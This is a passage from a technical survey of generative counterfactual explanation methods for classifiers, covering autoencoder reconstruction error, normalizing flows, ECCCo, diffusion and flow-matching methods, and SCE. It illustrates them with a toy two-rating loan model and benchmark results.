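Refused applicants can also get an explanation that reflects only the autoencoder's reconstruction error. An applicant at (1.0, 1.2) scores −0.2, but the autoencoder reconstructs that point as (1.1, 1.1), which scores 0.2.

### Measuring the error and adding it back

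The simplest check is to run the classifier on both x0 and D(E(x0)) and report the two scores. The share of test queries whose decision changes between the two is the flip rate of the autoencoder alone. A latent search with a flip rate of 95 per cent is much less impressive if reconstruction alone had already flipped 20 per cent of the queries.

Even if the decision doesn't flip early, part of the final change comes from the reconstruction:

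x′ − x0 = [D(z′) − D(z0)] − [x0 − D(z0)]

Here z0 is the query's code and z′ is the code at the end of the search. The first bracket is what the search changed, and the second is the reconstruction error. If an explanation lists only the total, the reader can't tell how much of each difference came from the search and how much is reconstruction error.

One fix is to store the residual r = x0 − D(z0) and add it to every candidate, so that the classifier scores D(z) + r. For the approved applicant, r is (0.3, −0.3), so the candidates are (z + 0.3, z − 0.3), which score 2z − 0.8. The search now starts from the applicant's real score of 0.2 and reaches the boundary at z = 0.4. The counterfactual is (0.7, 0.1). Both ratings have fallen by 0.1, so the unusual gap between them is unchanged.

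But a fixed residual may not suit an input that has changed a lot. In an image of a four, the residual contains the sharp stroke edges that the decoder blurred, and these can remain as a faint outline after the search has turned the four into something else. In tabular data, adding the residual can make a count negative.

### Flows that rebuild the query exactly

A normalizing flow has no reconstruction error because each of its steps is reversible, and its code has as many numbers as the input. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) searches these codes by gradient ascent until the classifier reaches a chosen confidence, 0.99 in most of its tests. The objective has no term that penalizes distance from the original input. "Diffeomorphic" refers to a smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

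Since a flow can represent every input, it can also represent adversarial examples. The search tends to avoid them because the flow rescales each step. If J lists how fast the input changes with the code, a gradient step in z of size η moves the input by about

η × JJᵀ∇f

where ∇f is the gradient of the score. A trained flow stretches the directions in which the data vary and squeezes the others. If the two ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, the flow can be linear, and JJᵀ is then the covariance matrix. It turns the lender's gradient of (3, −1) into (2.02, 1.94), so both ratings rise almost equally. From (0, 0), the search reaches the boundary at (0.98, 0.94), the same point as with the Mahalanobis distance. For the approved applicant at (0.8, 0.2), it finds a refusal at (0.70, 0.11), almost the same answer as with the residual.

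Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained flow, the part of the step that leads off the manifold shrinks to zero as the data get closer to the manifold. Their proof for autoencoders and GANs also assumes that the generator can reproduce all the data, which is false for the applicant at (0.8, 0.2).

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested the method on points along a helix in three dimensions, where they could measure the distance to the manifold exactly. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median distance was 2.34 when searching over inputs and 0.01 when searching over the flow's codes. For digits, faces and chest X-rays, they trained separate, simpler classifiers to check the results. These agreed with the new label significantly more often for the flow's counterfactuals than for adversarial examples. Adding REVISE's distance term made the counterfactuals more similar to the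 original faces, but the separate classifier agreed less often and the search took longer.

Agreement from a second classifier is good evidence that a change is meaningful, but poor evidence that the counterfactual is faithful to the first classifier. A counterfactual that faithfully exposes a peculiarity of the first classifier would fail this test.

Flows also need a lot of memory for large images because every layer has to be as wide as the input. For faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Dombrowski and colleagues switched to a pretrained GAN, even though it gave only approximate codes. The long codes of flows make random sampling slow, too. When Dombrowski and colleagues ran NAE, an attack that searches a generator's codes, with a flow, it succeeded for 438 of 500 faces and took a median of 15 minutes.

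For tabular data, *CeFlow* (2023) reports that using a flow gives more stable counterfactuals and a much faster search, and suggests that this is probably because the flow represents the query exactly. More recently, *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow on the level of agreement within an ensemble of classifiers, so that users can choose how much agreement a counterfactual needs.

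Exact reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a flow describes the data well. A flow deforms a simple distribution smoothly, so it can make the probability of an empty region small but not zero. Pegios and colleagues also trained a flow on their wavy surface with a hole in it. The flow represented the hole poorly, and the search paths went straight through it. Reconstruction error is also zero for every input, so odd queries have to be detected from their codes instead. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.2), for example, the gap between the ratings is three standard deviations from its average.

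### Blur, small groups and mixed codes

An autoencoder can also distort the inputs that the search passes through. VAEs tend to produce blurred images, and squared reconstruction error helps to explain why. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a stroke is black in half of the images that share a code and white in the other half. If black is 0 and white is 1, a decoder that outputs mid-grey has a squared error of 0.25 every time, while one that picks black or white is wrong half the time and has an average error of 0.5. Training therefore favours grey, which blurs the edge. In Dombrowski and colleagues' digit tests, a GAN's images had some stray pixels but were sharper than a VAE's.

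A classifier may depend on fine texture that the decoder blurs. The search then can't reveal this dependence, and the loss of texture may itself change the classifier's score. One can test for this by comparing the classifier's accuracy on real test images and on their reconstructions. A large drop on the reconstructions means that the autoencoder discards something the classifier uses.

Small groups are especially disadvantaged because training minimises the average error. Suppose a few of the lender's applicants are new to the country and their second rating is always half their first. Fitting them barely reduces the average error, so the decoder continues to output equal ratings. A refused newcomer at (0.6, 0.3) then receives the counterfactual (1, 1), which requires increases of 0.4 and 0.7. The same applicant would also reach the boundary at (0.8, 0.4), with increases of only 0.2 and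 0.1, so the autoencoder makes the loan look much harder to get than it is.

Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, found a small difference of this kind in photographs of celebrities. Their model's reconstruction error was 0.92 for men and 0.88 for women, and it recognised smiles with 89.9 per cent accuracy for men and 91.1 per cent for women. The accuracy for men varied by more than a percentage point between training runs, so the accuracy gap could be chance. The problem is plainer in the GAN faces of Dombrowski and colleagues, where reconstructions differed most from the originals when the picture was unusual. In one case the GAN failed to reproduce an arm properly. Anyone who uses latent search on people should report reconstruction error and early flips separately for each group.

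A single direction in the latent space can also change several features at once. In the model of Haselhoff and colleagues, the typical faces used to decide whether someone is smiling looked female, so moving a man's photograph towards one of them changes more than his mouth. The classifier itself uses those faces, so the mixture is part of its decision rule. With a separate autoencoder, the same change might come from the classifier or from the decoder. Joshi and colleagues could partly tell the two apart in their hair-colour experiment because they ran two classifiers with the same VAE. Some newer image generators separate such features better.

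### A good explanation of a bad classifier

Latent search can mislead even without any of these defects. The counterfactual (1, 1) for the applicant at (0, 0) is valid and realistic, and the autoencoder reconstructs the applicant perfectly. But the lender penalises a higher second rating. If an approved applicant at (1, 1) raised only that rating, to 1.1, the score would fall to −0.1 and the lender would refuse. Someone who reads the counterfactual would think that the lender rewards a higher second rating.

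The other lender's score, x1 + x2 − 2, increases with both ratings, but it equals the first lender's score whenever the ratings are equal. A latent search therefore takes the same steps and returns the same counterfactual for both lenders. Changing the loss, step size or stopping rule cannot reveal the difference, because the decoder never produces an input for which the two scores differ.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) object that all methods that rely on a separate generator move the job of learning what is realistic from the classifier to the generator. They trained a simple digit classifier with an accuracy above 90 per cent and no protection against adversarial examples, then used three methods to change a nine into a seven. Wachter and colleagues' search left the image almost unchanged.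 A method that minimises the classifier's uncertainty produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE produced a convincing seven. The classifier was highly confident in all three results, so validity can't show which best describes what the classifier has learned. The convincing seven might make a fragile classifier look trustworthy.

They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from p(x|y), the distribution of real inputs in the target class, and faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x|y), the distribution that the classifier's parameters θ imply.

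An ordinary classifier isn't built to generate inputs, but it does imply such a distribution. For each class it computes a raw score, the logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Altmeyer and colleagues define the energy of an input as minus the logit of the target class, and treat low-energy inputs as more likely. To draw a sample, they start from a random point and repeat

x ← x − (ε²/2)∇energy(x) + ε × random noise

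where ε is a small step size. Unfaithfulness is then the average distance from a counterfactual to these samples. Implausibility is the average distance to real records of the target class.

### ECCCo: searching with the classifier's own energy

Their method, ECCCo, minimises

classification loss + λ1 × distance from the query + λ2 × energy + λ3 × size of the prediction set

This method searches over inputs and needs no autoencoder. The energy term steers the search in different directions for the two lenders because their classifiers differ, so the explanations now differ too. The first lender's energy falls fastest along (3, −1), so the search raises the first rating and lowers the second. The other lender's energy falls fastest along (1, 1), so the search raises both ratings.

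However, the energy of a linear lender has no minimum. If the distance is squared and λ1 and λ2 are both 1, the energy and distance terms alone move the first lender's applicant to (1.5, −0.5), where the score is 3. Altmeyer and colleagues saw such overshooting when they didn't regularise the method properly, and needed a grid search to set the weights.

The last term comes from conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible classes instead of a single one:

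1. Set aside some labelled records.
2. Measure how badly the classifier fits each one, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct class.
3. Find the value that 90 per cent of these measurements don't exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new input, include every class whose measurement is at most 0.7, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

A candidate with class probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets a set containing both classes, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets a set containing only the first. Penalising large sets therefore pushes the counterfactual away from inputs the classifier is uncertain about. ECCCo uses a smooth version of the set's size so that the penalty has a gradient.

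Altmeyer and colleagues compared the methods on several types of classifier, including an ensemble of ordinary neural networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate inputs as well as classify them and so should represent real data better. ECCCo+ is a version that searches only along the main directions of variation in the data. These are the results for California housing data (lower is better).

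| Classifier and method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, Wachter search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary ensemble, REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary ensemble, ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary ensemble, ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| Joint energy ensemble, Wachter search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy ensemble, REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy ensemble, ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
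| Joint energy ensemble, ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |

REVISE's counterfactuals are almost equally implausible for the two ensembles, although one ensemble has learned far more about the data than the other. Someone who looked only at these counterfactuals couldn't tell which classifier was better. ECCCo's counterfactuals do show the difference, because their implausibility falls from 1.94 to 0.69 with the better ensemble. For the joint energy ensemble, REVISE's counterfactuals are as faithful as ECCCo's, which suggests that realism and faithfulness conflict mainly when the classifier is poor.

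The faithfulness scores are weaker evidence. ECCCo has a built-in advantage because it minimises the same energy that generates the samples for the test. On handwritten digits, its lead over REVISE was tiny with a simple network (0.243 against 0.248) and disappeared with a convolutional one, where its counterfactuals were also less plausible than those from Wachter and colleagues' search. The claim that ECCCo is plausible exactly when the classifier has learned realistic patterns is therefore too strong.

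Most of the effect comes from the energy term. For the ordinary ensemble, removing the energy term raised unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 4.03, while removing the conformal term raised it only to 3.70. ECCCo+ was noticeably less faithful than ECCCo for the simple digit network. Altmeyer and colleagues think fragile networks may react to small variations that ECCCo+'s shorter code omits, so even mild compression can hide what a classifier does. Their faithfulness test also requires gradients, so it can't be used on decision trees.

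### Whether unrealistic inputs matter

There is a reasonable case for hiding this behaviour from applicants. A loan applicant needs a profile that people can reach, and (0.6, −0.2) isn't one. *Counterfactual Training* similarly describes plausible recourse as advice that should leave applicants resembling people who have repaid their loans. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, training doesn't determine the classifier's gradient in directions that lead away from real data. On this view, the lender's negative weight is an accident of training, and an explanation that included it would describe something that never affects a decision.

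The argument depends on unrealistic inputs never reaching the classifier, and in practice some do. The approved applicant at (0.8, 0.2) may have a low second rating because of a clerical error. If the agency corrects it to 0.8, the score falls from 0.2 to −0.4 and the lender withdraws its approval because the applicant's record has improved. Fraud and changes in the population can also produce combinations that are missing from the training data. An auditor therefore needs the faithful counterfactual, even if it would be useless as advice. The applicant may be better off with the plausible one, as long as nobody presents it as a description of how the lender weighs the ratings.

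### Training the classifier to give realistic answers

If a faithful counterfactual looks absurd, another response is to fix the classifier. *Counterfactual Training*, published in January 2026 by a team that includes three of the researchers behind ECCCo, generates counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning. For each one, it draws a real record x⁺ from the target class and adds this term to the training loss:

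energy(x⁺) − energy(x′)

Minimising this term makes the real record more typical of the class and the counterfactual less so. With the first lender's counterfactual at (0.6, −0.2) and a real approved applicant at (1.2, 1.2), one gradient step of size 0.5 on this term changes the lender's weights from (3, −1) to (3.3, −0.3). The second weight rises faster because the counterfactual differs most from the real applicant in the second rating, and it becomes positive after more steps. The loss also includes the adversarial training mentioned earlier and, to keep training stable, a penalty on large energies.

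The researchers tested it on nine datasets, with an ordinary neural network as the baseline and ECCCo as the search method. Average implausibility fell by almost 60 per cent on a synthetic set of concentric circles, by about 10 per cent on three real tabular datasets and by about 6 per cent on handwritten digits. It did not change significantly on the Adult income data or on a synthetic set of overlapping clusters. The researchers suspect that Adult's many categorical features make it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, improved by 34 per cent on Adult but was too noisy to show whether the digits had improved.

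These gains came with a drop in the share of valid counterfactuals, from 99 to 68 per cent on Adult and from 100 to 72 per cent on credit-card data. The implausibility figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so on these datasets they leave out many of the harder queries. The researchers argue that longer searches would recover some of the lost validity.

The method can also make a classifier depend less on immutable features, by ignoring any implausibility in those features during training. Protecting age or certain pixels usually brought counterfactuals closer to the query, though they moved 18 per cent further away on the credit-card data and 35 per cent further on the digits. A shorter distance is a poor sign that the classifier ignores age. On Give Me Some Credit, the distance fell by 66 per cent while the measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. On the credit-card data,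 where the distance grew, the network stopped using age altogether.

When REVISE was the search method during training, it generally gave smaller improvements than ECCCo and sometimes made the counterfactuals less plausible. We would expect this from Altmeyer and colleagues' objection, since training on counterfactuals can do little to correct a classifier's faults if the autoencoder has already hidden those faults.

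Haselhoff and colleagues take a different approach and make the classifier part of the autoencoder. Their GdVAE learns a normal distribution of codes for each class, with the mean as the class's prototype, and uses Bayes' theorem to find the most likely class for a code. If two classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the log-odds are linear:

f(z) = wᵀz + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_target − μ_original)

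where the two μ are the class prototypes. No search is necessary, because the closest code with the desired log-odds δ is

z′ = z + w(δ − f(z))/‖w‖²

For example, let the code be a single number, with prototypes at −1 and 1, a variance of 1 and equally common classes. Then f(z) = 2z. A query with the code −0.8 has log-odds of −1.6. A target probability of 0.9 means log-odds of 2.2, and the formula gives z′ = 1.1. The decoder then runs once to produce the image.

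Since the classifier works from the code, the calculation starts from the same information as the original decision, and an early flip like the one at (0.5, 0.5) can't occur. Reconstruction can still cause an error after decoding, because when the model encodes the finished counterfactual image, it may get a code other than z′ and so a different probability. Haselhoff and colleagues add a loss that penalises this mismatch during training, but it only partly works. They requested probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 and compared them with the probabilities the model gave the decoded images. With a version of the formula that accounts for the variance in each latent dimension, the correlation was 0.95 for digits and 0.82 for smiles.

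Moving straight towards the other class's prototype raised the correlation for smiles to 0.89, but the faces became blurred and less like the person in the query. The GdVAE can also be less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it classified 65 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for a similar network with a separate classifier. Like Clarity, the GdVAE can't explain an existing classifier.

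## Newer generators: diffusion, flow matching and foundation models

A photograph contains far more detail than a handwritten digit, which a short code can describe. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and hair, skin, lighting and background vary largely independently. A small VAE blurs much of this detail. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) names this blur and the unstable training of GANs as the drawbacks of earlier generators, and says that diffusion models have since become the standard. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) left one VAE-based method out of its tests on small colour photographs because reconstruction errors would have dominated that method's results.

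### Ruling out the obvious change

Shortly before diffusion models arrived, in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) produced more informative counterfactuals with a VAE by restricting which parts of the latent code a search may change. They argued that most counterfactual images are trivial. A counterfactual for a smile classifier usually adds or removes a smile, which tells the developer nothing about why the classifier makes mistakes.

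Their method, DiVE, uses a VAE whose training encourages the numbers in the code to vary independently, so that ideally one number controls hair colour and another the smile. It then measures each number's influence on the decision with the Fisher information matrix:

F = average of ∇log p(y|z) ∇log p(y|z)ᵀ

Here p(y|z) is the probability the classifier assigns to class y for the decoded image, and the gradient is with respect to z. If the log-odds are linear in the code with weights w, the kth diagonal entry is p(1 − p)w_k². If two numbers in the code have weights of 3 and 0.5, and the probability is 0.5, their entries are 2.25 and 0.0625, so the first number has 36 times the influence of the second. The first number probably encodes the smile, so DiVE holds it fixed and has to flip the decision some other way, which may expose a dependence on hair colour or gender. In practice, DiVE divides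 the numbers into groups and searches for one counterfactual per group.

For a classifier that decides whether a face is young, 19 per cent of the counterfactuals from an earlier latent search were non-trivial. DiVE achieved 44 per cent without the Fisher matrix, 43 per cent when it sorted the latent variables by influence, and 51 per cent when it used the matrix to group variables that affect the decision together.

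Rodríguez and colleagues counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if a separate face-recognition network gave a different prediction from the classifier. An adversarial example would also pass that test. The VAE makes ordinary adversarial examples unlikely, but it also limits DiVE to finding shortcuts that some part of the latent code can produce in an image.

### Passing the classifier's gradient through denoising steps

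A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise. Training mixes a real image x with random noise ε,

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where α_t falls from 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. At α_t = 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The network sees x_t and t and predicts the noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. To edit an existing image, it adds noise only part of the way and denoises from there, so the layout survives while the model redraws the details. The noisy image plays the role of the code z, although it has as many numbers as the original.

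A classifier can steer the denoising, but its gradient is not very informative on noisy images if it was trained only on clean ones. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, solved this with a method called DiME. At each step, DiME fully denoises a copy of the current image and runs the classifier on the clean copy. It computes the gradient of a classification loss plus a perceptual distance from the query, and uses this gradient to shift the next denoising step. Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through all the steps that produced the clean copy, which would take too much memory, so DiME instead takes the gradient with respect to the clean copy and divides it by √α_t.

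The nested denoising is slow. DiME starts at step 60 of 200, so the copies alone need about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the network. If the decision doesn't flip, DiME raises the weight of the classification loss and starts again. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) introduced FastDiME, which estimates the clean image in one step by subtracting the predicted noise. According to Sevellec and colleagues, this makes it about 20 times faster. *MaskDiME* (2026) also confines the edit to relevant regions, which helps when the change is local, such as a smile, but not when it affects the whole picture.

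DiME's images were far more realistic than DiVE's by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares network features of generated and real images. For smiles, DiME's FID was 3.2 and DiVE's was 29.4 (lower is better). A face-recognition network identified 98.3 per cent of DiME's counterfactuals as the same person, compared with 97.3 per cent of DiVE's. For the "young" classifier, DiVE preserved identity slightly more often. Oueslati and colleagues point out that a counterfactual resembles its query so closely that the FID often misses artifacts, so the improvement in FID probably overstates the gain in realism.

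ACE (Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations, which has nothing to do with the tabular method of the same name) passes the gradient through the noising and denoising instead. The two-rating lender shows why this helps. Suppose the denoiser replaces both ratings with their average. Each output then depends on each input at a rate of 0.5, and the score's gradient of (3, −1) becomes

(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × −1, 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × −1) = (1, 1)

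The part of the gradient that would push the ratings apart has disappeared. A diffusion model similarly suppresses image changes that it would treat as noise. ACE finishes by restoring the original pixels outside the region that changed.

In both methods, the diffusion model generates the details. The classifier's gradient may push the image towards a different mouth, but the diffusion model determines what the teeth look like, and they vary with the random noise. Jeanneret and colleagues consider this variation an advantage because several counterfactuals can reveal several weaknesses. However, some of the differences between a single counterfactual and the query may come from the random noise.

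### Learning a route from one class to another

Flow matching replaces step-by-step guidance with a learned route. A program draws one point x₀ from a starting distribution and one point x₁ from a target distribution, then picks a point on the straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, for t from 0 to 1

A network takes x_t and t as input and learns to output the direction x₁ − x₀. After training, a new starting point is moved to the target distribution in many small steps, each in the direction the network outputs. Where training routes overlap, the network learns their average direction. If half of the routes from 0 lead to 10 and half lead to 20, the best output at the start is 15, so the way training pairs the points affects the directions the network learns.

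*LeapFactual* applies this to the codes of an existing VAE or GAN. Its flow connects random noise with the codes of each class, as labelled by the classifier. To explain a query, it runs the flow backwards under the current class, which removes the information about that class, and then forwards under the target class. Suppose the codes of refused applicants centre on 0, those of accepted applicants centre on 2, and the boundary is at 1. One complete leap would move a query with the code 0.3 to 2.3, keeping its deviation of 0.3 from the class centre.

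That is much further than necessary, so *LeapFactual* takes many partial leaps. With a step size of 0.1, each leap removes a tenth of the old centre and adds a tenth of the new one. The code moves through 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 1.1, where the classifier predicts the target class. The current and target classes are then the same, so each leap removes as much as it adds and the code stops moving. To get a more typical member of the class, the method can take further leaps that add slightly more than they remove.

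On handwritten digits, *LeapFactual* reached the target class 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.8 per cent for a gradient search with the same VAE. It also changed stroke thickness only half as much. It doesn't need the classifier's gradient, so it can also explain decisions that people make. *LeapFactual* simulated such decisions by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to label 20,000 generated faces as smiling or not. After 20 leaps, 99.3 per cent of new faces had changed label.

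The extra leaps helped when the counterfactuals were used to train the classifier. The researchers trained a galaxy classifier on a fifth of the available images, then added its counterfactuals to the training data, labelled with their target classes. Those that stopped at the boundary lowered its accuracy from 81.1 to 79.7 per cent, while those that continued further into the target class raised it to 82.4 per cent. A weak classifier's boundary is in the wrong place, so many images just past it don't belong to the target class. A network of another type trained on all the real images reached 85.3 per cent, so counterfactuals were a poor substitute for more data.

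*LeapFactual* still depends on its VAE or GAN to turn the final code into an image. Sevellec and colleagues' CounterFlow removes this step by learning a route directly between images. One network covers all pairs of classes because it receives the current and target classes as inputs. During training, a VAE helps to pair each image with the target-class image that has the nearest code. A second loss penalises the route if the classifier doesn't recognise the target class near its end. The VAE isn't used when explaining a query, so its reconstruction errors can't appear in the result.

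On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, CounterFlow produced a valid counterfactual every time. Its images were closer to real members of the target class than those of an older GAN-based method (an FID of 62.5 against 115.0), and it needed less than half the computation. Choosing pairs at random instead of by VAE code made the images drift further from the original class. FastDiME flipped only 16 per cent of decisions in this comparison but all of them in another group's test on smiles, so it may have been badly suited to this dataset.

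The main doubt about CounterFlow is whether its counterfactuals are faithful to the classifier. In most of the examples shown, the decision flips early and the rest of the route makes the image more typical of its new class. The classifier influences training through its labels and the second loss, but the digit classifier in these tests was 99.9 per cent accurate, so nearly all its labels were correct. Another accurate classifier with quite different weaknesses might get nearly the same counterfactuals. The tests also used images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

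### Switching a named concept on or off

Oueslati and colleagues put a list of named concepts inside the diffusion model. Halfway through its denoising network, a layer predicts attributes such as "smiling" and "young", and the rest of the network works from these predictions. To make a counterfactual, the user overwrites one attribute, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1. The model predicts the noise both with the new attribute and without any instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

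guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the attribute − w × prediction without it

With a guidance weight of w = 3 and predictions of 0.5 and 0.4 for one value, the guided prediction is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8. At each step, a classifier's gradient shows which regions matter for the target concept. Only those regions are edited, and the rest is restored from the query.

The concept edits changed pixels 31 per cent less on average than a diffusion method that uses classifier gradients throughout. A face detector failed on 2.4 per cent of the concept edits, compared with 3.8 per cent of the gradient method's results. The concept edits changed the classifier's decision slightly less often, in 97.9 per cent of cases compared with 99.8 per cent.

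In a harder test, both methods had to add beards to women, a combination that almost never occurs in the training photographs. The gradient-based method flipped the classifier's decision for 75 per cent of the images, often by adding unconvincing facial hair. The concept method flipped 1.3 per cent and otherwise left the beard out. Oueslati and colleagues present this as preserving the correlations in the data, but it limits the method's use for auditors, who can't use it to see how a classifier treats combinations that the method's generator doesn't produce.

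Setting "smiling" to 1 is also the kind of trivial edit that DiVE is designed to avoid. The user decides which concept changes, and the classifier affects only where the change is made, so the method is better for checking a suspicion about a named attribute than for discovering an unknown shortcut.

### Diffusion for tables

A diffusion model for tables has to add noise to categories as well as numbers, and a gradient can't move an applicant gradually from "renter" to "owner". In Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, each category becomes a set of soft weights that add up to 1:

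weight_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / sum over j of exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

Here π_i is the model's probability for category i, g_i is random noise and τ is a temperature. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give weights of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1 the first weight is 0.999, which is almost a definite choice. The classifier's gradient can now shift the weights at every denoising step. Low temperatures make the gradients erratic or even cause them to vanish, so the method starts with a high temperature and then lowers it.

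For an immutable feature, the method inserts a noisy copy of the applicant's own value at each step, so the other features can adapt to it.

On four datasets, between 94 and 99 per cent of the counterfactuals were valid, and their categories matched the distribution in the target class more closely than those of REVISE or C-CHVAE. On every dataset, they were further from the query than the counterfactuals found by Wachter and colleagues' search, with a mean squared distance of 0.59 against 0.34 on Lending Club loans. The classifier had the same architecture as the diffusion model's own network, so these results don't show how the method would perform with the classifiers that lenders normally use.

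On the Lending Club data, the classifier's decisions depended mostly on the credit score. The diffusion method changed both the score and the length of the loan, while the other methods changed the score but not the length. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage of the diffusion method because its results look more like real approved loans. But an applicant who reads such a counterfactual may think the length of the loan mattered a lot to the decision. The same problem arises with the invented lender who decided on postcode alone.

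### Realistic images that still fool the classifier

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* argues that a realistic counterfactual can still be an adversarial example, contrary to the hope behind all these generators. A generator removes changes that lead away from real images, but a classifier's output can also have small, accidental bumps along the manifold of real images, and a search for the smallest change can easily find them.

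Suppose a number z describes how broadly a person smiles, and the classifier's score is z − 1, so it reports a smile when z is above 1. Suppose training has also left a narrow bump around z = 0.2 that raises the score by 1. A search from z = 0 then flips the decision at z = 0.2, where the score is 0.2, but the face there is realistic and not smiling.

The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), the method proposed in that study, searches with a smoother copy of the classifier. If the bump is 0.1 wide, averaging the score over a window of 0.5 reduces its height from 1 to 0.2. The smoothed score at z = 0.2 is then −0.6, and the search continues to a real smile at z = 1. Averaging over images directly would take too long, so SCE trains a second network to imitate the classifier on ordinary, blended and adversarially altered images. It also gives this network smoother activation functions. The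 search then repeats these steps:

1. Add noise to the current image, denoise it, and pass the smooth copy's gradient back through the denoising.
2. Move the image along this gradient, with a penalty on the total change.
3. Block any direction that an earlier counterfactual for the same query has already used.
4. Restore the original pixels outside the changed region.
5. Stop if the original classifier's decision has flipped.

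To test whether a flip is specific to one network, the researchers trained another imitation of the classifier from different random starting weights. A flip that relies on a small bump should fail on this network, while a real smile should flip the prediction of both.

One of the tests used photographs of faces with a planted shortcut. The researchers added a mark like a copyright tag to the bottom right corner so that it went along with smiling, and trained a classifier on the result. DiME flipped 88.5 per cent of its decisions, but only 12.4 per cent of those flips carried over to the new network. SCE flipped 94 per cent, and all of them carried over. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all queries with a flip that carries over:

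| Images and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 97% | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| Blond hair | 41% | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| Smiles with a tag | 19% | 11% | 9% | 94% |
| Smiles with a tag, vision transformer | 32% | 14% | 8% | 42% |
| Tissue samples | 16% | 41% | 46% | 53% |
| Synthetic squares | 3% | 9% | 9% | 96% |

SCE comes last on ordinary smiles, where it flipped only 81 per cent of decisions. ACE flipped 99 per cent, and nearly all of its flips carried over to a second network. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, about a third of SCE's flips failed to carry over. SCE also flipped barely half of the decisions about tissue samples. The other methods flipped more of these, but their flips carried over less often.

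The test may favour SCE, because the network that checks the flips and the one that guides SCE's search are both imitations of the classifier. Even so, the gap of 83 percentage points on the tagged faces seems too large to explain this way, and DiME's low rate is a reason not to rely on the flip rate alone.

The researchers also removed SCE's parts one at a time on the synthetic images. These show a square on a background, and the classifier has learned to use the brightness of the background instead of the square's. The last column is the share of classification errors that disappeared after the researchers used the counterfactuals to retrain the classifier:

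| Version | Flip rate | Flips that carry over | Diversity | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| Without the diffusion model | 49% | 41% | 75% | 33% |
| Without smoothing | 2% | 50% | 37% | 0% |
| Without the limits on changed pixels | 100% | 94% | 7% | 69% |
| Without blocked directions | 98% | 89% | 7% | 90% |

Smoothing does more here than filter out accidental flips, because the search hardly ever succeeds without it. This may not hold for faces, where ACE worked well on smiles without smoothing. Blocking directions made the counterfactuals much more varied but improved the repair only slightly.

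### Repairing a classifier with its own counterfactuals

To retrain the classifier, a teacher looks at each counterfactual that flipped the decision. The teacher discards the image if the feature that should matter has changed, because the classifier was right to change its decision. If only the tag or the background has changed, the teacher adds the image to the training data with its original label. The classifier learns from many such images to ignore the tag.

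This tests more than how the explanations look. On the tagged faces, SCE's counterfactuals removed 70 per cent of the errors on test images without the planted correlation, compared with 38 per cent for ACE's and 3 per cent for DiME's. An image that flips the prediction by accident teaches the classifier little about the tag. The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the right answers, so a person who overlooked subtle changes would probably remove fewer errors.

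Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on SCE, later found in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that even flips that carry over can be meaningless. On randomly chosen faces, SCE often flipped the hair-colour decision by painting masks and textures over the face, which can fool both the classifier and its imitations. The researchers therefore give more weight to the repair than to any score computed from the counterfactuals themselves.

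### Editing one direction in a foundation model

Bender and colleagues also remove the search. Their method, DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder), encodes images with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and used as a base for other systems. The foundation model stays unchanged, and a diffusion model learns to generate images from its codes.

The edits come from a dictionary of directions in the code space. If annotated images are available, the dictionary can align its directions with the annotations. Otherwise it can come from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each code as the sum of a few directions out of thousands. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, such as water or graffiti. For each query, DiDAE then works in this order:

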